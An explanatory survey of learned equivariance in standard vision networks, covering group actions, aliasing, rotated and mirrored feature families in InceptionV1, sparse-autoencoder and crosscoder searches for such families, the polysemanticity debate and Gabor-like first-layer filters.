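# Learned equivariance in standard vision networks and how to measure it

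## What equivariance means and how a network can learn it

A function is equivariant when transforming its input, for example by rotation, changes its output according to a fixed rule, so that the new output can be computed from the old one. Vision networks are functions from images to outputs such as labels or object outlines, and many of their tasks have symmetries. Mirroring a photograph of a cat, for example, leaves the label "cat" unchanged and flips the cat's outline. An engineer can force a network to respect such a symmetry by restricting its weights. An unrestricted network can also learn to respect it, to varying degrees, through training, and this is called learned equivariance. In an early paper, *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) framed the matter as a question of how a network's internal features encode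 transformations of the image.

### Groups, actions and four edge filters

A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. For example, rotating by 90 degrees and then by 180 is the same as rotating by 270, and rotating by 270 undoes a rotation by 90. Shifts by whole pixels also form a group, as does the pair "do nothing" and "mirror left to right".

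A group action is a rule that gives the effect of each transformation g in a group on an object x, written gx. The transformation that does nothing must leave x unchanged, and applying h and then g must have the same effect as applying the combined transformation gh. The same group can act differently on different objects. For example, a quarter turn acts on a square image by moving its pixels, and it may act on a list of numbers by reordering them.

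A function f is equivariant to a group of transformations if f(gx) = g f(x) for every g in the group and every input x. Here g acts on the image on the left side of the equation and on the output on the right. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, stress that these two actions need not be the same. Invariance is the special case in which g does nothing to the output, so f(gx) = f(x).

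Suppose the first layer of a network has four edge filters. A filter is a small grid of weights. The network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, and the sum is the filter's response at that place. The filter at 0 degrees responds where brightness rises toward the right, the one at 90 degrees where it rises upward, and the other two where it rises to the left and downward. The layer then replaces negative responses by zero, an operation called ReLU. Add a fifth filter that compares a spot with its surroundings and looks the same after any quarter turn. Now turn the image counterclockwise around one patch and read off the responses at that patch:

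| Filter | Original image | After a quarter turn | After a half turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, 0° | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge, 90° | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Edge, 180° | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Edge, 270° | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Spot | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A quarter turn of any image reorders the four edge responses from (a, b, c, d) to (d, a, b, c). Two quarter turns have the same effect on the list as one half turn, and four restore the original order. This reordering is therefore an action of the group on features instead of pixels, and the set of four filters is equivariant to these turns. The spot filter on its own gives invariance.

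Responses away from the centre of rotation also move. Each filter produces a grid of responses, one for every position in the image, called a channel or feature map. Cohen and Welling show that filtering a turned image gives the same map as turning the filter back, applying it to the original image, and then turning the result. The turned image's 90-degree map is therefore the original image's 0-degree map, turned. This makes the stack of four edge channels equivariant, although no single channel is equivariant by itself.

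The example fails if one filter, say the 180-degree one, is missing. The 270-degree filter responds to the turned image as the missing filter would have responded to the original, and the other three filters' responses to the original don't determine that value. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, checked a case of this kind on all 65,536 two-valued images of 4 by 4 pixels. For a symmetric filter, the coarse-grained response to the original image determined the response to the turned image at every quarter turn, and vice versa. For a single edge filter, this held only at the half turn, where only the sign of the response changes.

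A network could replace the four oriented channels with a simpler invariant one by taking the largest of the four edge responses. This would give 5 in every column of the table and discard the orientation. Cohen and Welling point out that later layers need such information, since invariant features cannot show whether the parts of an object are in the right arrangement. A circle detector, for instance, needs differently oriented arcs at different places. A network can keep its earlier features equivariant and combine them into invariant ones in later layers.

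An intermediate layer's hidden action is the rule by which its features change when the input is transformed. This rule is usually unknown in a network that has learned its symmetry, because no one specifies which channels should change places. If the same four filters were in a different order, the quarter turn would permute the channels differently.

### What three kinds of network have by design

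A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies each filter with the same weights at every position in the image. Shifting the image by a whole number of pixels therefore shifts the feature maps by the same amount, except for effects at the borders. This makes convolution equivariant to translation by design, though the downsampling inside most CNNs weakens this property. Convolution is equivariant to rotation or mirroring only if the filters happen to make it so, as in the table.

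A vision transformer (ViT), introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers update each token with a weighted average over all tokens, with weights computed by comparing tokens in pairs. Attention alone is equivariant to any reordering of the tokens, meaning that shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way. This symmetry is of limited use for images. *Harmformer* (2024) explains that it holds for patches, while shifts and rotations act on pixels and so change what is inside each patch. ViTs also deliberately break the reordering symmetry by adding a learned vector to every token to mark its position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training,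 so the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches. Some later transformers encode only the offset between two patches. This restores equivariance for shifts by whole patches but, according to Michaeli and Soudry (2025) in *Alias-Free ViT*, not for shifts by single pixels.

MLP-Mixer (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) also works on patches but has neither convolution nor attention. It alternates two small fully connected networks. One mixes the channels within a patch and uses the same weights for every patch, so it commutes with any reordering of patches. The other mixes information across patches, with a separate weight for each pair of positions, and has no symmetry under shifts. None of the three architectures has rotation or mirror symmetry by design.

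Sharing weights in this way is called tying. Two tied weights are one number used in two places, so they stay equal during training. In a CNN, the weight from one position to another depends only on the offset between them. A fully connected layer from a 32 by 32 grayscale image to a map of the same size has 1,048,576 weights, while a convolution with a single 3 by 3 filter has nine. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the general condition as W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)), meaning that the weight from unit a to unit b equals the weight between their transformed counterparts. Group convolution imposes this equality for rotations or reflections too.

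### How training can produce the same structure

Training can also produce roughly equal weights without tying them. Natural images contain edges and curves at many orientations, so detectors for many orientations are useful. Olah and colleagues found rotated copies of the same detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier from the 2010s. Engineers can encourage this by training on transformed copies of the data (data augmentation) or by penalizing differences between the network's outputs for an image and its transformed copy. Both methods influence what the network computes without tying its weights.

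A network can also learn a symmetry through how it compares points, without learning rotated copies of its units. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a small transformer on objects given as sets of points in space, with 16 rotated copies of each object. Its attention weights stayed nearly the same when they rotated objects from outside the training set. The attention score between points x and y has the form xᵀBy, where B is a matrix of learned weights. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the inner product of the two points, which depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, and rotation changes neither. The score need not be exactly proportional to the inner product, because attention depends only on differences between scores. The experiment used point sets, not photographs,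 so it shows that a transformer can use this mechanism but not how far image models do.

### Sampling and aliasing

A digital image samples a continuous scene on a grid, and the spacing of the grid limits how fine a detail it can represent. Eight samples per unit of length can represent frequencies up to 4 cycles per unit. A wave of frequency 5 produces the same samples as a wave of frequency 5 − 8 = −3, meaning three cycles per unit in the opposite direction. At sample number k, the first wave has gone through 5k/8 cycles and the second through −3k/8. The difference is exactly k whole cycles, so the two waves have the same value at every sample. This effect, in which fine detail appears as coarse detail, is called aliasing.

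Aliasing causes no error when the wave shifts by whole samples. Moving the wave by one sample, or 1/8 of a unit, changes the true phase by 5/8 of a cycle and the aliased phase by −3/8, which again differ by one whole cycle. Moving it by half a sample changes the phases by 5/16 and −3/16 of a cycle. These differ by half a cycle, so the values that the aliased reading predicts have the opposite sign from the true ones. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, describe this as a translation by the wrong amount, since the aliased component moves 3/5 as far as it should and in the opposite direction.

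Most CNNs are not exactly shift-equivariant because they downsample their feature maps. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates this with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block. Pooling the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal is first shifted by one place, with the end wrapping around, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The pattern changes because a one-pixel shift in the input corresponds to half a sample in the output. After one such halving, equivariance is guaranteed only for shifts by an even number of pixels. Each further halving doubles that step, so after five halvings it is guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. Blurring before discarding samples reduces the error.

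Operations such as ReLU also cause aliasing, because bending a smooth wave creates finer detail than the grid can hold. Aliasing also affects transformers. Michaeli and Soudry tested a small transformer with a sampling scheme that guarantees invariance to whole-pixel shifts. The predicted class stayed the same for 100% of test images after a random whole-pixel shift, but for only 87.5% after a half-pixel shift. In a version with anti-aliasing filters, it stayed the same for 98.7% after a half-pixel shift. A test that used only whole-pixel shifts would have missed the first model's weakness.

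Rotations, too, are exact in some cases and approximate in others. A quarter turn of a square image only rearranges the pixels. A turn of 30 degrees puts most pixels between grid points, so software has to estimate the new values from neighboring ones, which blurs the image and cuts off its corners. The network then receives a slightly damaged image, and the damage causes some of the measured error. Schlesinger and colleagues compared raw pixels with their rotated copies, without using a network, and found a discrepancy of exactly zero at quarter turns and a small positive one at the angles in between.

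### The output and the layers

A measurement of equivariance can test whether a network's output respects a symmetry or whether each layer does. The task usually determines the action on the output. For example, when an image is mirrored, its class label should stay the same and its segmentation map should flip. Nothing specifies the action on a hidden layer, so the tester has to assume one, fit one, or use a test that doesn't need one.

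A network's output can be invariant or equivariant even when its layers are not equivariant. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) gives a minimal example. A network takes two numbers, its one hidden unit receives only the first, and the weight from that unit to the output is zero. The output is always 0, so swapping the inputs cannot change it. But after the swap the hidden unit receives the second number, which cannot be computed from the first, so the hidden layer is not equivariant. The unit has no effect on the output, and setting its input weight to zero as well makes every layer equivariant. The paper also describes a more realistic case, a set of images in which an important feature always appears in several orientations at once. Detecting the feature in one orientation is then enough for an invariant output on those images, so the hidden layer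 need not encode the others.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that such exceptions disappear under a condition called identifiability. Roughly, this means that two sets of weights that compute the same function can differ only by a relabeling or rescaling of hidden units, ignoring inactive and duplicate units. Rotating the input is equivalent to changing the first layer's weights, and rotating the output back is equivalent to changing the last layer's. If the network is equivariant, these two changes together leave its function unchanged. By identifiability, the old and new weights then differ only by a relabeling or rescaling of hidden units, which is how the rotation acts on the hidden layers.

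It is less clear how many networks used in practice the theorem covers. Identifiability is proven for some networks, including fully connected ones with the smooth tanh activation, but remains an open question for deep ReLU networks and standard attention. The theorem also excludes skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged and appear in most modern vision models. ReLU is difficult to analyze because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so a pair of units can pass a signal through unchanged. Bökman and Kahl show that when a ReLU layer has a linear hidden action, that action can only permute units and rescale them by positive factors. The exchange of the four edge filters is an action of this kind. Neither result determines which permutation a particular trained network uses.

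## Finding rotated and reflected copies of a feature by inspection

The most direct way to find which units (channels of a layer) exchange activations when an image is rotated is to inspect them one at a time. A team at OpenAI began doing this for the image classifier InceptionV1 in 2018, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes the method.

The work starts with feature visualization, which makes a picture of what each unit responds to by repeatedly adjusting an image's pixels to raise the unit's response. Everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the response, so the picture is evidence of causes, not just correlations. But an image built to be extreme may not be typical, so the team also collected photographs that activate the unit strongly, moderately and weakly. Photographs alone would be misleading, because many of those that most strongly activate one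 curve unit show clocks. The visualization shows that the unit is responding to the curve rather than the clock.

Next, the researcher groups units whose pictures match after a rotation, a mirroring or some other change. This grouping is a guess based on resemblance, so the researcher tests it by rotating photographs that activate one unit and recording the responses of the whole group. If the units are rotated copies, the first unit's response fades as the image turns while the response of the unit at the next orientation grows, and this repeats from unit to unit through the full rotation.

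Olah and colleagues call this joint tuning and list it among seven tests for any proposed feature. Three others use visualization, photographs and artificial images, respectively. The last three check whether the weights into the unit form a sensible way to detect the feature, whether later units use its output as expected, and whether a circuit with hand-set weights behaves the same way.

### Ten curve detectors

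The team applied all of this to ten units in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels and prefers a different orientation. Most of the detailed numbers are for one of them, unit 379.

Unit 379 fires in only 11% of cases, and its average value before the ReLU is about −200. To find out what makes it fire, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's responses, into four groups: curves in the unit's orientation, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The images came in equal numbers from successive bands of response strength. The groups separated cleanly by response, with strong responses to curves in the unit's orientation and the most negative values for curves more than 45 degrees off.

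Strong responses are rare, though, and most positive responses are weak. When each level of response is weighted by how much it adds to the unit's average output, curves and imperfect curves account for 55%, which sounds low for a curve detector. The team attributed this to faint curves in many of the "no curve" images, which they noticed when they traced which parts of the image had driven the response. That is plausible, but the team had proposed the label themselves and made this correction after seeing the result.

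When the team rotated photographs that activate one of the ten units, each unit's response followed a bell-shaped curve centered on its preferred angle. As one unit's response fell, the next unit's rose, and together the curves covered all 360 degrees.

Photographs don't come labeled with angle and radius, so the team also drew its own curves and varied both. Some of these simple drawings drove a unit to 24 standard deviations above its average response. Color, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Tight curves activated a unit over a wider range of angles than flat ones, as expected, because a tight curve contains more directions (a full circle contains all of them). The team then replaced the curves with sharp angles. Responses had local peaks where one side of the angle lay along the preferred curve, and were strongest where the whole angle most resembled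 that curve. They also grew as the corner became rounder, which would not happen if the unit merely responded to any line in the right direction.

Barely perceptible changes to the angle or curvature in the drawings sometimes moved the response by several standard deviations. The copies resemble each other in their broad tuning, but a test with one or two stimuli could therefore give a poor estimate of how well they match.

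Curve units exist in four successive layers. In the two layers before mixed3b, they also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, but in mixed3b they no longer do. In the layer after it, some apparent curve detectors are better described as object detectors. Photographs showed that one of them responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. It had looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles.

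In the article on naturally occurring equivariance, Olah and colleagues treat the ten units as carrying an action of the group of ten rotations, which would be multiples of 36 degrees. Rotating the image by 36 degrees would then pass each unit's response to the next. They say that this holds only approximately. The tuning plots show why, since the ten preferred angles are unevenly spaced, with two wide gaps on one side of the circle and smaller ones opposite. If a curve is rotated to an angle in one of these gaps, no unit is tuned to that angle, as with the missing 180-degree filter in the four-filter example. Each unit responds to a broad range of angles, so the neighboring units still respond a little and some of the information survives.

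### Families found in InceptionV1

The same procedure turned up many other families, and Olah and colleagues sorted them by the transformation that relates their members:

| Family | Members differ by | Same unit again after |
|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | Rotation | 360° |
| High-low frequency detectors | Rotation | 360° |
| Edge and line detectors | Rotation | 180° |
| Hatch texture detectors | Rotation | 90° |
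| Color center-surround detectors | Hue | Full circle of hues |
| Color contrast detectors | Hue and rotation | 180° in both |
| Circle detectors | Size, across layers | Never |
| Dog snouts, S-curves, human beside animal | Mirroring | Two mirrorings |

A high-low frequency detector responds to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) presents it as a feature that researchers had not expected, unlike curve detectors, which were already known from the visual cortex of animals. The detector probably helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. A half turn swaps its two sides, so the family must cover 360 degrees, whereas line detectors need to cover only 180 because a line looks the same after a half turn. The edge detectors in the table must ignore which side is brighter, unlike the simple edge filters in the earlier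 example, which change under a half turn.

Color contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. For example, a unit might detect green on the left and purple on the right. Rotating this unit by 180 degrees swaps the two colors, and so does shifting both hues halfway around the color wheel. A grid of eight hues and eight orientations therefore has 64 entries but only 32 different detectors.

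Scaled copies of a feature are mostly in different layers, with small circle detectors in early layers and large ones in later layers. Scaling is therefore awkward to describe as a group action on the features of one layer, because enlarging the image moves the response to another layer.

Rotated families are most common in the early layers. In the middle layers, they are less prominent than pairs of left-right mirror images. This is probably because a dog in a photograph may face either way but is seldom upside down, while an edge can lie at any angle. Mirroring also adds nothing new for a plain arc, because the mirror image of an arc is an arc at another angle. But no rotation turns an S-curve into its mirror image, so detecting both takes two detectors.

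Some families of units fit the definition of equivariance only loosely. One family has units for long-snouted and short-snouted versions of the same dog head, and a network trained to recognize places has units that vary with camera perspective. No simple operation on pixels lengthens a snout, so the equation f(gx) = g f(x) does not strictly apply.

### Reading the symmetry in the weights

Copies of a feature could in principle respond similarly but be wired differently. The weights show whether they also work in the same way. Olah and colleagues distinguish three kinds of circuit, according to whether the input features, the output features, or both change when the image is rotated.

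High-low frequency detectors get their orientation from the spatial arrangement of their unoriented inputs. In the previous layer, one combination of units responds to fine texture and another to smooth texture, whatever the direction. The detector at 0 degrees takes positive input from the fine-texture combination on one side of its window and from the smooth-texture combination on the other. The detector at 90 degrees has nearly the same grid of weights, rotated by 90 degrees, and the next detectors continue the pattern.

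This produces equivariance. Let H(p) be the fine-texture response at position p, and w(p) the weight that the 0-degree detector gives it, so that its fine-texture input is the sum of w(p)H(p) over all positions. For a rotation R, the copy at that angle has weights w(R⁻¹p). Rotating the image by R moves the fine-texture responses without otherwise changing them, so the new response at p is H(R⁻¹p). The copy therefore receives the sum of w(R⁻¹p)H(R⁻¹p), which is the original sum with its terms in a different order. The smooth-texture input works the same way, so after the ReLU, the copy's output on the rotated image equals the 0-degree detector's output on the original.

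Circle detectors do the opposite, combining inputs that have an orientation into an output that has none. At each place on a ring, the circle detector takes positive input from the curve detector whose orientation fits the ring there. Suppose it uses four curve detectors, for the top, right, bottom and left arcs, and an imperfect circle produces responses of 4, 3, 5 and 2, which total 14. Rotating the circle a quarter turn moves each response to the next curve detector and to the next place on the ring, where the circle detector has its weight for that curve detector. It therefore adds the same four numbers and gets 14 again. Both changes are needed to keep the total the same, because the sum would differ if the curve detectors changed places but the weights had no matching spatial layout.

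InceptionV1 contains this wiring at several sizes. Early layers combine small curves into small circles, and later layers do the same with large curves. In a related circuit, short line segments at right angles to the radius form a circle detector, while segments along the radius form a detector for lines that spread out from a point. Color contrast units feed color center-surround units in the same way, and their weights follow the pattern of the high-low frequency circuit with inputs and outputs swapped.

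Mirrored pairs can feed an invariant unit too. In *Zoom In*, the main example is a dog-head circuit with separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. The pathways run through three layers and inhibit each other at each step, then both excite a unit that responds to either. The network could have used a much cruder method, such as responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals that face right, which is evidence that the separate pathways matter.

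In the third kind of circuit, both the earlier and later units have orientations. Curve detectors in mixed3b draw mainly on simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the layer before. Each connection between two curve units is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Between units of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later unit adds up evidence for small pieces of curve at each point along a larger one. Earlier units of the opposite orientation have negative weights along that curve. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the earlier unit fits the larger curve better.

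For four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart, there are 16 such connections. If the circuit were exactly equivariant, rotating the early and late units by the same angle would only rotate the grid of weights between them. Four grids would then determine all 16, or 100 weights instead of 400. This is the condition W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)) from the discussion of tied weights, with T a rotation. Nothing ties the weights in InceptionV1, and they follow this pattern only roughly.

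Olah and colleagues chose these four curve units because their wiring was clean and their spacing even, so other members of the family may fit less well. The 5 by 5 grids of weights are calculated by multiplying two successive sets of weights, rather than stored in the network, and this calculation ignores the ReLU between the two sets.

Similar rules hold for other transformations. A color center-surround unit excites the later unit for the same hue, inhibits those for slightly different hues, and has almost no effect on those for very different hues, so the weight depends only on the distance between the hues on the color wheel. A circuit can also be equivariant in one respect and invariant in another. For instance, a horizontal line detector takes positive input from color contrasts across the line and negative input from contrasts at right angles to those, regardless of hue.

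### A hand-built copy and a forced one

Someone who has spent months looking at a network may see patterns that are not important to it. The team tried twice to rule this out.

In one, they wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of a new network by hand, without training. Olah describes it as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) then compared the artificial curve units with the natural ones on drawn curves, and found that the artificial units approximated the natural responses across a range of radii and orientations. The wiring described above is therefore enough to produce curve detectors with roughly the right tuning. InceptionV1's units may also do other things, since *Zoom In* reports many smaller weights whose role the team did not understand.

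The other attempt tested a prediction that, if rotated families are a natural way to process images, a network forced to have rotated copies should use them for the same features as InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues trained such a network on ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train InceptionV1. Its design loosely followed InceptionV1, but half of the units came in 16 forced rotations and the other half had to be rotation-invariant. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, it learned counterparts of several of InceptionV1's large families: curve detectors, object-boundary detectors, detectors for sharp protruding curves, and detectors for fur parting in a particular direction.

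The architecture guarantees the 16 copies, so the finding here is which features the network copies. The evidence is encouraging but rather weak. The team matched the features by eye, reported no success or failure rate, and had put no effort into tuning the network, whose test accuracy they call abysmal. A network that classifies poorly might still learn good early features, but it would be better to repeat the comparison with one that classifies well.

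Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in other standard networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and a 50-layer residual network), but they present this evidence as anecdotal. Curve detectors also appear in vision transformers.

### Gaps, labor and automatic searches

Inspection is slow. The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. By 2020, according to Olah's slides, they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Unlike methods that match channels automatically, inspection requires someone to notice each family before anyone can test it. Even in a confirmed family, one unit may be wired slightly differently or have a small exception, and treating it as an exact copy would hide this.

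Looking only at single units can also miss copies, because a layer might represent a curve at some angle by a combination of units, none of which detects it cleanly. Sparse autoencoders search for such combinations. They approximate a layer's list of activations x as b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, with a constant vector b. Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, meaning a weighted combination of units, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of it in x. Training penalizes reconstruction error and large fᵢ, so that only a few directions are active at a time. Researchers then interpret these directions, called features, instead of the units.

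In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers. The autoencoder for mixed3b had eight times as many features as inputs. When tested on drawn curves like those the OpenAI team had used, some features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to curves at angles those units missed. An uncategorized unit in an earlier layer split into several features, including detectors for brightness gradients at various orientations. So a single confusing unit can contribute to several members of a rotated family.

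Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. As the penalty rose, the feature that responded to both orientations weakened and the other two grew stronger. This supports the suspicion, although a heavier penalty also changes which features an autoencoder learns, regardless of how the network represents curves.

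The extra curve detectors don't settle how many copies there are. A curve halfway between two preferred angles weakly activates both units, and an autoencoder with spare features can learn a separate one for this joint response. Gorton later pointed to evidence that the curve features form a continuous family. If so, ten units and a larger number of features could both be samples from that family. *The Missing Curve Detectors* is also an early report based on examples rather than a survey. It used only one branch of mixed3b, and follow-up experiments showed that many features are spread over several branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in that branch.

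After training an ordinary sparse autoencoder, researchers still have to sort its features into families. Gorton (2024) built the transformations into the training instead, in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*. The method takes the activations of mixed3b at one point of an image and learns to predict the activations at the corresponding point in 32 versions of that image (16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, and their mirror images). Each feature then has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version. For example, the block for a quarter turn describes the layer's activity on the turned image when the feature is present in the original.

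To compare two features, Gorton rearranges the blocks of one according to each of the 32 transformations and keeps the highest similarity:

S(i, j) = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g fⱼ)

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are the two features' lists of blocks, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Two detectors for the same curve at different angles score high because some rotation lines them up. Grouping features by this score gave clusters that largely matched the families people had found by hand, and these clusters were more clearly separated than those formed from the features of a standard sparse autoencoder.

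The blocks of a single feature show its symmetry. A curve feature's blocks match again only after a full turn, while a line feature's blocks match after 180 degrees. This recovers two rows of the table above without anyone looking at pictures of units. However, the researcher must choose the group beforehand, and Gorton judged the clusters from a two-dimensional plot rather than a numerical score.

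*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) studies changes of size using two numerical criteria instead of visual judgment. ResNet18 is an 18-layer network in which each block adds its input to its output. The same channel therefore appears in the input, in the output before the addition, and in the sum. Longon proposed that the input holds a small version of a feature and the output a large version, so that the sum responds to both.

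The first criterion takes the picture that most excites the input channel and enlarges it by a factor of two. The output channel must respond more to the enlarged picture than to the original. The second requires the sum to respond about equally to the input's favorite picture and the output's, with a ratio between 2/3 and 3/2. Channels passed both in four blocks:

| Block | Channels that passed | Share of the block |
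|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6 | 9.4% |
| 2.0 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 2.1 | 23 | 18% |
| 3.1 | 46 | 18% |

This lets the network combine scaled copies of a feature from different layers. InceptionV1 has no such additions, so a later unit needs suitable weights to combine them. To see whether the scale-invariant channels affect recognition, Longon fixed their outputs at their average values and measured accuracy on images enlarged by cropping away 10 to 50% of their width and height. As a control, Longon did the same to an equal number of random channels that had failed the criteria. Relative to the control, disabling the scale-invariant channels reduced accuracy more on enlarged images than on normal ones, at every level of enlargement. The mechanism is probably real, but it may account for little of the network's tolerance to changes in size, because the effect was small and the criteria rely on artificial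 pictures.

### Whether a unit has one job

Sorting units into families assumes that each unit mainly detects one feature. *Zoom In* described exceptions, which it called polysemantic neurons. The best known responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The article rejected the idea that these share some subtle visual property. It proposed superposition as the explanation, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading them over shared units. If superposition were common, a search through single units could miss whole families.

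Cammarata, a coauthor of that article, now argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the famous examples were misread. One of them was a car feature that seemed to be spread across a group of dog units. In the original interpretation, later units recovered the car from that combination, but Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses it. According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata also attributes the cat-and-car unit's responses to a V shape common to cats and cars. The team's approach to curves suggests a way to decide between the 2020 article's and the 2026 essay's conflicting interpretations of this unit, by drawing the V without the cat or the car and measuring the response.

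Cammarata attributes the confusing units in InceptionV1's late layers to problems with its architecture. When the network has later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations.

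Two studies from November 2026 suggest something similar about language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what activates it. The neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, which is compatible with a neuron having several jobs at different times. One neuron promotes the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in another language model have either a single role or one that far outweighs the rest, but that some are genuinely polysemantic.

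*Media Monitor* cites two researchers who doubt the broader conclusion. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings are understood. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested the related claim that only a few neurons matter for each word or word fragment. Across 23 open language models, larger models needed more neurons to keep their predictions nearly unchanged, though these were a smaller share of the total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. This makes a complete description harder to reach, even if each neuron has a simple function.

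None of the language-model results measures rotation or mirroring. The part of the dispute relevant to symmetry in vision networks is Cammarata's rereading of InceptionV1, which mostly concerns the late layers. Rotated families are concentrated in the early layers, where the team could already explain most units in 2020. Even there, the presumption can change the result. The double-curve units in mixed3b help cover the angles that the ten ordinary curve detectors leave out, so a researcher who excludes them for having two preferred orientations will report a less complete family.

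## Gabor-like and harmonic filters: how to recognise them and why they form

Copies of a feature are easiest to look for in the first layer, because its filters apply directly to pixels and their weights can be viewed as small pictures. In networks trained on photographs, many of these pictures show a few parallel stripes that fade toward the edges, which is the shape of a Gabor function. That function has a formula, so a researcher can measure how closely a filter matches it instead of judging by eye.

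### The Gabor function

A Gabor function is a wave multiplied by a Gaussian window, a bell-shaped bump that makes the wave fade with distance from its center:

G(x, y) = A exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) cos(2πx′/λ − φ)

x′ = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ

y′ = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ

The center is at (x₀, y₀), and the wave varies in direction θ with wavelength λ and phase φ. The window has width σ₁ along the wave and σ₂ across it, and A sets the overall strength. *Optimal Control with Natural Images* (2024) uses the seven parameters other than A. A simpler version, as in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026), has a round window at a fixed center.

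The phase determines whether the filter detects edges or lines. A phase of 90 degrees turns the cosine into a sine. With A = 1, θ = 0, a wavelength of 8 pixels and a round window of width 2, the weights along the middle row are then about −0.23, −0.61, −0.62, 0, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.23. This filter responds where brightness rises toward the right, like the 0-degree edge filter in the earlier example. A phase of 0 gives a positive stripe with a negative one on each side, which responds to a bright line.

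Rotating a Gabor with a round window by 180 degrees flips the sign of x′. Since cos(−u − φ) = cos(u + φ), this is the same as changing the phase from φ to −φ. The line filter stays the same, so its family repeats after 180 degrees, while the edge filter changes sign and its family repeats after 360 degrees.

*Filter Banks*, a chapter of an MIT vision textbook, explains that a narrow window shows precisely where a pattern is but leaves its frequency vague, while a wide window does the reverse. As the window widens, the Gabor approaches a plain wave.

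### Fitting a Gabor to a learned filter

Fitting a Gabor means adjusting its parameters to minimise the squared difference from the learned weights. The search can settle on the wrong stripe spacing, so it helps to start from the strongest frequency in the filter's Fourier transform and to try several starting points. The usual score is the correlation between the learned and fitted weights.

*LGN-CNN* (2019) reports a mean correlation of 0.72 between the first-layer filters of an ordinary CNN and the Gabor functions fitted to them. A filter with that correlation shares only about half of its variance with its fitted Gabor (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The mean was 0.935 in a second network, which has an extra single-filter layer in front. However, the Gabors in that network were fitted to the learned filters after convolution with the extra filter, so some of the improvement may come from the convolution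 rather than from the learned filters themselves.

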